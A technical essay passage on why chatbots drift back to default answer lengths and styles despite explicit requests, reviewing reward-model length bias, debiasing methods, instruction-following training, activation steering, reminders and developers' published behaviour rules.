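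Suppose A and B are otherwise equally good, the judge's taste for length adds 0.6 to B's log-odds, and B's miss counts as 1. With a δ of 1, the win rates are:

| Method | A wins |
|---|---|
| Raw choice by a judge who ignores the request | 35% |
| Length-controlled | 50% |
| Length-controlled, with credit for obeying | 73% |

Adding the obedience term to the regression and then ranking models by β alone would defeat the purpose, because it would remove the contribution of obedience from the ranking, just as it removes that of bold text.

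It may also be hard to estimate δ from existing comparisons. If judges ignore requests, the estimate will be close to zero, and researchers will have to decide how much obedience should count. In 2025, *Style Outweighs Substance* reported that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of abilities such as instruction following. The comparisons would also have to include requests for both long and short answers, or the formula couldn't distinguish a penalty for disobedience from a dislike of length.

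*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) avoids estimating δ by counting any answer over a word limit as a loss. It adds a limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, equal to the length of the shortest answer that three strong models gave without a limit. That answer is also the opponent, so the opponent always meets the limit. If the tested model's answer does too, an AI judge compares the two without seeing the limit.

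GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of the comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it only 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. When they stayed within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of the time and Llama about 43%, though not on the same set of questions. Llama's higher score therefore came from obeying more often, and a user who never sets a limit might still prefer GPT-4 Turbo. The paper reports both how often each model broke the limit and how often it won, so readers can weigh the two. However, the rule is harsh, because an answer one word over the limit loses just like one ten times too long.

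Another way to measure M is to count how often users have to correct a model. Arena's steerability score for agents used to depend on whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since September 30, 2026, the score has also rewarded getting things right the first time, and it penalizes repeated corrections more than a single correction that the model acts on immediately. But the score covers mistakes of every kind, so it doesn't show how often users had to repeat a request about style.

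## Changing models so that explicit requests prevail

A developer who wants a chatbot to obey instructions like "in under 50 words" can make it briefer in general or make it follow users' requests more closely. Testing only with requests for short answers can't show which change occurred.

Model B is the hypothetical chatbot whose responses always fall 80% of the way from the requested length to its default of 150 words. The table shows how many words it would write after each change.

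| Change to Model B | No request | Asked for 50 words | Asked for 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 130 | 180 |
| Default halved | 75 | 70 | 120 |
| Pull reduced from 0.8 to 0.2 | 150 | 70 | 270 |

Halving the default length and weakening the model's pull toward it shorten the 50-word answer equally. But halving the default moves the long answer further from the requested length, while weakening the pull corrects most of the error in answers that are too long or too short. Only weakening the pull makes requests prevail, yet much of the published work tries to change the default.

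### Taking style out of the reward

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, sets style against correctness. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain, it starts with a good answer and a worse one to the same prompt, both detailed and formatted. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, so that each exists in a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting. Pairing every version of the good answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons, divided into three groups:

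- Easy, where the good answer is the more elaborate one
- Normal, where both answers have the same style
- Hard, where the worse answer is the more elaborate one

A reward model that scored answers only on their content would be about equally accurate on all three. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. It picked the good answer 87.6% of the time on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

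They then changed the weight of each training pair. They estimated each pair's susceptibility, which is how much the reward model's errors on each group would change if the pair had slightly more weight. They used these estimates to choose weights that should reduce errors on Hard but increase them on Easy, and retrained the reward model.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, avoided retraining the reward model. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with five features of an answer: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. They held these neurons at their median values whenever the reward model scored an answer. They compared this with an older method that estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts that amount.

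The table shows the percentage of comparisons each reward model got right. GRM and FsfairX are the two small reward models that Shinoda and colleagues edited.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Neurons held at medians | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
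| GRM | Length subtracted | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Neurons held at medians | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| FsfairX | Length subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

A biased reward model gets many Easy comparisons right because of its bias, so a successful correction should lower its Easy score. Shinoda and colleagues instead count it in their method's favor that the Easy score hardly falls. With length subtracted, GRM scores nearly the same on all three groups, as a reward model that ignored style would. The same correction went too far with FsfairX, which then did best when the good answer was the plainer one. Holding the neurons at their medians left most of the original differences between groups in place in both models.

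Reweighting the training pairs closed more than half of the gap between Easy and Hard, partly because Wang and colleagues chose the weights using errors on RM-Bench itself. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The reweighted model also got worse at one kind of safety question, and the researchers traced most of that loss to a small class of training pairs. The weights they calculated for the 9B model worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so other developers might not have to repeat the calculation for each model.

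Liu and colleagues edited only the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of a long list of numbers representing the answer. Their method, BiasReducer, finds the combination of numbers that changes with a feature such as length, and reduces the weight on that combination. For each new set of answers, it picks the features that seem to influence the scores most, without knowing which answers people preferred. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of public votes designed to bring style into conflict with people's choices, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, still only about as accurate as guessing.

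Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train two small assistants. Qwen3 4B wrote 274 words on average before this training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 301, 318 and 291. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the answers from the models trained with the edited reward model higher for Qwen and about the same for Llama.

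Shinoda and colleagues found no such drop in length. Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 2,193 characters after training on preferences that GRM had labeled, and 2,201 when they held GRM's neurons at their medians. A small penalty for every character cut the average to 1,571, but the answers scored slightly lower on one of two quality tests.

RM-Bench varies the style of the answers while keeping the user's request the same, and the lengths of the trained assistants' answers reflect their defaults. These results therefore show how to weaken a default, as in the second row of the Model B table.

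### Why ignoring length isn't enough

Suppose a user asks for under 50 words, and two otherwise equally good answers are 45 and 200 words long. A reward model that ignores length and has learned nothing about word limits gives both the same score, so training doesn't favor either one. If the assistant broke such limits four times out of five before training, it will still do so afterward.

To reward brevity only when the user wants it, training must use a score in which the effect of length depends on the request. A 45-word answer should score higher after a request for "under 50 words" and lower after a request for "at least 150 words". Removing an overall preference for length doesn't create this dependence.

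Some corrections could even make length limits harder to learn. If the neurons that track length are held at a constant value, the rest of the reward model loses one way of telling 45 words from 200. BiasReducer doesn't change the internal representation, so if the reward model represents "this answer meets the limit" separately from length, that signal can still raise the score. An easy test would be to repeat the Hard comparisons with a length limit added to the prompt and check whether a corrected reward model favors the answer that obeys it.

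Removing a length bias may still help if the reward model already rewards obedience to some extent, which would explain the better instruction-following that Li and colleagues found. But the reward model has to learn to do this, most directly by training on explicit requests.

### Training on requests a program can check

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for meeting the requests in a prompt. A program checked length, format and required keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged everything else, such as style. Each gave a score of 1 if the answer met every request it checked, and 0 otherwise. The reward was the average of the two scores, so an answer could earn 0, 0.5 or 1.

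Dividing the work made sense because the two checkers failed at different things. When Peng and colleagues had each checker pick the answer that followed instructions better, QwQ-32B did poorly on length and keywords, while code was of little use for style. Together they chose correctly 58.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for QwQ-32B alone.

The models could already comply more often than they usually did. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer rose by over 20 percentage points for each model when it had 64 attempts instead of one. This kind of training makes compliant answers more likely, so it can help most when a model already succeeds sometimes.

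The table shows the percentage of prompts in which the trained models met every request.

| Model | Training | IFEval | Third turn of a conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT (8B) | Before | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT (8B) | After | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7B) | Before | 59.9 | 32.7 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7B) | After | 75.6 | 41.9 | 26.5 |

The models also improved on the second and third tests, which use other benchmarks. This is encouraging because all the training examples were single exchanges. The models did about as well as before, or better, on most tests of math and general knowledge. The first model even beat the standard release of Tulu 3, which its developers trained from the same starting point with about 271,000 preference pairs and some checkable instructions.

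It is less clear whether the training taught the models to depart from their defaults. Peng and colleagues took existing answers, had a language model describe requests that each answer already satisfied, and added these to the prompt. For length requests, they used a script that measured the existing answer. This avoids requests that can't be met, but many of the existing answers came from datasets written by language models, so a request could easily match what a chatbot would write anyway. If an existing answer has 180 words and the chatbot's default is about 180, a request for "about 180 words" gives the chatbot no practice in departing from its default.

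The datasets may also lean toward long answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* cites a 2024 finding that simply choosing the longest examples for supervised training is a strong method. If a developer chose examples this way and then based length requests on the lengths of those answers, few of the requests would be for short answers.

### A proposal for balanced training pairs

Developers could adapt the idea of reverse-keyed questionnaire items to training by giving a model opposite requests for the same task, so that it can't earn the reward for obedience by habitually writing long or short answers. This proposal needs testing against ordinary instruction training.

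For example, a developer could prepare a 45-word answer and a 220-word answer to a question about how vaccines work. The developer would label the short answer as preferred when the prompt includes "use at most 50 words" and the long one as preferred when it includes "use at least 200 words". Because the answers are the same in both cases, only the request can explain the different labels.

Let γ be the reward model's general bonus for the long answer and δ its reward for obeying. The correct answer's lead over the other one is then:

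δ − γ when the user asks for a short answer

δ + γ when the user asks for a long answer

If the training data contain only requests for short answers, the labels depend only on δ − γ, the weight on obedience minus the weight on length. A reward model could fit them equally well by rewarding obedience (δ = 1, γ = 0) or by penalizing length (δ = 0, γ = −1). The second model would penalize an essay even when the user had asked for one.

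Opposite requests remove this ambiguity. With δ at 1 and a length bonus γ of 0.6, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two correct choices probabilities of 60% and 83%, so the chance of getting both right is 50%. Without the bonus, each probability is 73%, and the chance of getting both right rises to 53%. A length penalty of the same size would lower that chance as much as the bonus does. Since training raises the probability of the correct labels, it pushes γ toward zero and δ upward.

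Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a fix that always put the unwanted feature in the rejected answer, which may be why it overcorrected for lists. In balanced pairs, each feature appears in the preferred answer as often as in the rejected one.

Any difference in quality between the two answers cancels out along with the length bonus, so these pairs teach the reward model nothing about content. The developer would still need ordinary pairs, and pairs in which both answers follow the request but one is more informative. Otherwise, a 45-word answer could score highly even if it were nonsense. The training data should also include prompts with no style request, to preserve the developer's intended default.

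With a checking program like the one in *VERIF*, the developer doesn't need to prepare the answers, because the model can attempt the task under each request and the program can score the attempts. Requests about lists and headings are as easy to reverse as requests about length, but requests about hedging need more care. "Pick one" and "compare both" are good opposites, as long as the reward for picking one doesn't penalize the model for saying how sure it is.

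### Editing a style into the model

Developers can also change a model's style without changing the reward, by using activation steering. They first find the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the style, which is the average difference between the activity with the style and without it. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model writes.

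In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested steering on three small models with 50 prompts, 150 features and many strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. The feature doesn't appear if the strength is too low, and the answer becomes incoherent if it is too high. When they steered a model toward emojis and asked what machine learning is, a low strength produced an ordinary sentence, a suitable one produced a sentence with emojis, and a high one produced only a row of emojis.

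Surface features such as emojis, capital letters and bold text were the hardest to steer. Depending on the model and the method used to find the direction, 7% to 15% of attempts succeeded, compared with 13% to 30% for behaviors such as asking a clarifying question. These averages include steering strengths that had no chance of working, so the best strength for each feature would succeed more often. The rates could be lower for surface features because a narrower range of strengths works for them.

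That range is also hard to guess, because it differed about twentyfold between some models and between some methods. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activity over the first few tokens. It scored about 0.7 on features it hadn't seen, where 1 is perfect, which was good enough to make finding a good strength much less work.

Fan and colleagues left out cases where the unsteered answer already had the feature, so steering succeeded only when it changed the default. But no user had asked for the feature, and adding emojis is different from removing a habit. Testing whether steering could remove the bullet points that remain after a user asks for "no lists" would require a separate experiment.

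*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* makes the change permanent by building the direction into the model's weights. The table shows averages for Llama 3 8B over eight styles, including concise and verbose. GPT-4 judged whether each answer had the intended style and rated its quality out of 10.

| Method | Answers in the requested style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
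| Instruction in the system prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Training on preference pairs | 82% | 7.71 |
| Edited weights | 95% | 7.13 |
| Edited weights, then preference training | 96% | 7.95 |

On these averages, a system prompt produced higher adherence than editing, although the researchers write that editing produces much higher adherence. Editing did better only on a mixture of styles. After editing, 95% of answers were both pessimistic and poetic, while a system prompt asking for mixed styles worked 75% of the time. The editing strength mattered here too. Values between 1.1 and 1.4 worked best, and at 1.0 only 45% of answers had the style.

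For a single request in a short prompt, asking the model worked at least as well as editing it. An edit might be more useful in a long conversation, where a request can lose its influence as the context grows. But an edit also applies to every user of that copy of the model, which is a drawback when one user wants two sentences and another wants a full report.

### Repeating the request

Reminders keep the request close to the reply it applies to. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared ways of giving them. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four AI judges rated 18 symptoms, such as distractibility, for a total score from 0 to 54.

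Some conversations had no reminder. In others, the model received a general two-sentence reminder or the full character description again, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had drifted by more than about four points. In the last condition, a separate model identified which symptoms had drifted and wrote a specific correction. The last column shows how much each type of reminder slowed the decline after reminders began.

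| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| General | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| General | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder was not reliably better than sending reminders on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more of them (a median of four or five, compared with three). Waiting also lets the style slip before it is corrected. Restating the full description worked somewhat better than the general reminder, but the difference was not significant when Leins and colleagues analyzed the severe and moderate characters separately.

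The specific correction did far better, but part of its advantage comes from how it was measured. The model that wrote the corrections saw the judges' ratings of all 18 symptoms and the target for each, and the final score was the sum of the same ratings. Ratings on a different scale would show how much of the gain was real.

The general and full reminders had only a brief effect. Each one stayed in the context for a single reply. The average score barely changed in stretches with a reminder but fell by about five points in stretches without one, a figure that includes the early drop before any reminders. Giving five reminders instead of three helped only a little.

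Playing a character is a larger task than leaving out sympathy, and these conversations contained no requests about format. Still, the result is consistent with that of the spoken models, which kept a sad voice better after someone asked them to recall the instruction. A chatbot could store a user's style requests and repeat them in a few words next to each new message. The specific correction suggests also describing the slip: "The last two replies opened with condolences. Begin with the next step."

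### Settings and developers' rules

Product settings let a user choose a default without writing a request. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels, and stated in its documentation that explicit instructions take priority over the setting. It also added preset personalities to ChatGPT that month.

A setting mainly moves the default, so it can help a user who always wants short answers without making the model any better at following explicit requests. It also offers a way to measure the pull, or how much the default affects answers to those requests. Suppose a model writes 400 words by default on the high setting and 200 on the low one, and its answers to "use 100 words" average 130 and 110 words. The default moved by 200 words and the answers by 20, so the pull is 20/200, or 0.1. A constant shift doesn't affect this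 result because it is the same at both settings. If explicit instructions take priority, answers to the request should be the same length at every setting.

Developers also publish rules about which defaults users may change. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the rules around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

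Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the levels of authority essentially unchanged. Neither users nor developers can override root-level rules. Users can override user-level rules with an explicit request. Guidelines are weaker still, and the context alone can override them, for example when someone who writes short, plain messages would evidently like short, plain replies.

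The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. The rules therefore offer little justification for a bulleted list after a user has said "no lists", and such a list is better explained by habit or error. Under the new memory rules, as Mowshowitz summarizes them, a model may use what it knows about a user to adapt its answers, but not to override the details of a request. For example, a chatbot that remembers that a user loves detail should still keep to 50 words when that user asks for 50.

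It isn't always obvious what counts as style. The deleted passages included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which Mowshowitz argues are not matters of style. A user who wants steps without sympathy is asking for a change of tone, and a model could make that change while still taking into account whether the steps are safe.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as centered on character and virtue, and OpenAI's document as based on rules of action. The constitution also includes some firm rules for high-stakes cases. Companies that build on Claude can adjust its other defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits those companies set. For example, users can ask for blunt feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, provided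 nothing indicates that they are at risk.

Written rules help researchers decide which failures count as overrides, but they don't show how a model behaves. According to KIberblick, OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### From measurement to repair

These methods address different faults, so a developer should find out which fault a model has before choosing a method. The proposed procedure below combines the measurements from earlier sections with the repairs in this one.

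The developer first measures the default on a varied set of tasks, then requests shorter and longer answers on the same tasks to estimate the constant shift c and the pull λ.

| Result | Repair to try |
|---|---|
| Requests work, but the default is too long | Correct the reward or change the setting |
| The same error at every requested length | Adjust the number in the request |
| Errors toward the default from both sides | Train on opposite requests |
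| Early replies comply and later ones don't | Repeat the request near the latest message |
| Misses that grow with the requested length | Count with a program and try again |

Adjusting the number is the cheapest repair, and rearranging the earlier formula, y = r + c + λ(D − r), shows when it works. To get w words from a model with a default of D words, the user has to request:

r = (w − c − λD) / (1 − λ)

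For Model A, which has a constant shift of 40 words and no pull, this means asking for 40 fewer words than the user wants. Software could subtract the 40 words automatically, without the user knowing.

To get a 50-word answer from Model B, which has a default of 150 words and a pull of 0.8, a user would have to request (50 − 120) / 0.2, or −350 words. This is impossible, since even a request for zero words would get 120. If training reduced the pull to 0.2, a request for 50 words would get 70, and the user could get exactly 50 by requesting 25. Training can therefore be useful without removing the whole pull, because users can correct for a smaller pull by changing the number they request.

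After any repair, the developer should test the model on tasks and lengths that weren't used in the repair. A model trained on 50-word and 200-word explanations might be tested on 30-word emails, 400-word reports, and requests about lists, which weren't in the training. The training may have helped the model follow these other requests too, or it may have taught the model only to write at the two trained lengths.

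The new test should also include prompts with no style request, to check whether the model's default style has changed, and requests for long answers, to check whether the model now gives short answers even when asked for long ones. The developer should compare the content of the short answers with that of unrestricted answers from before the repair, because a model can meet a 50-word limit by leaving out a warning the user needed.
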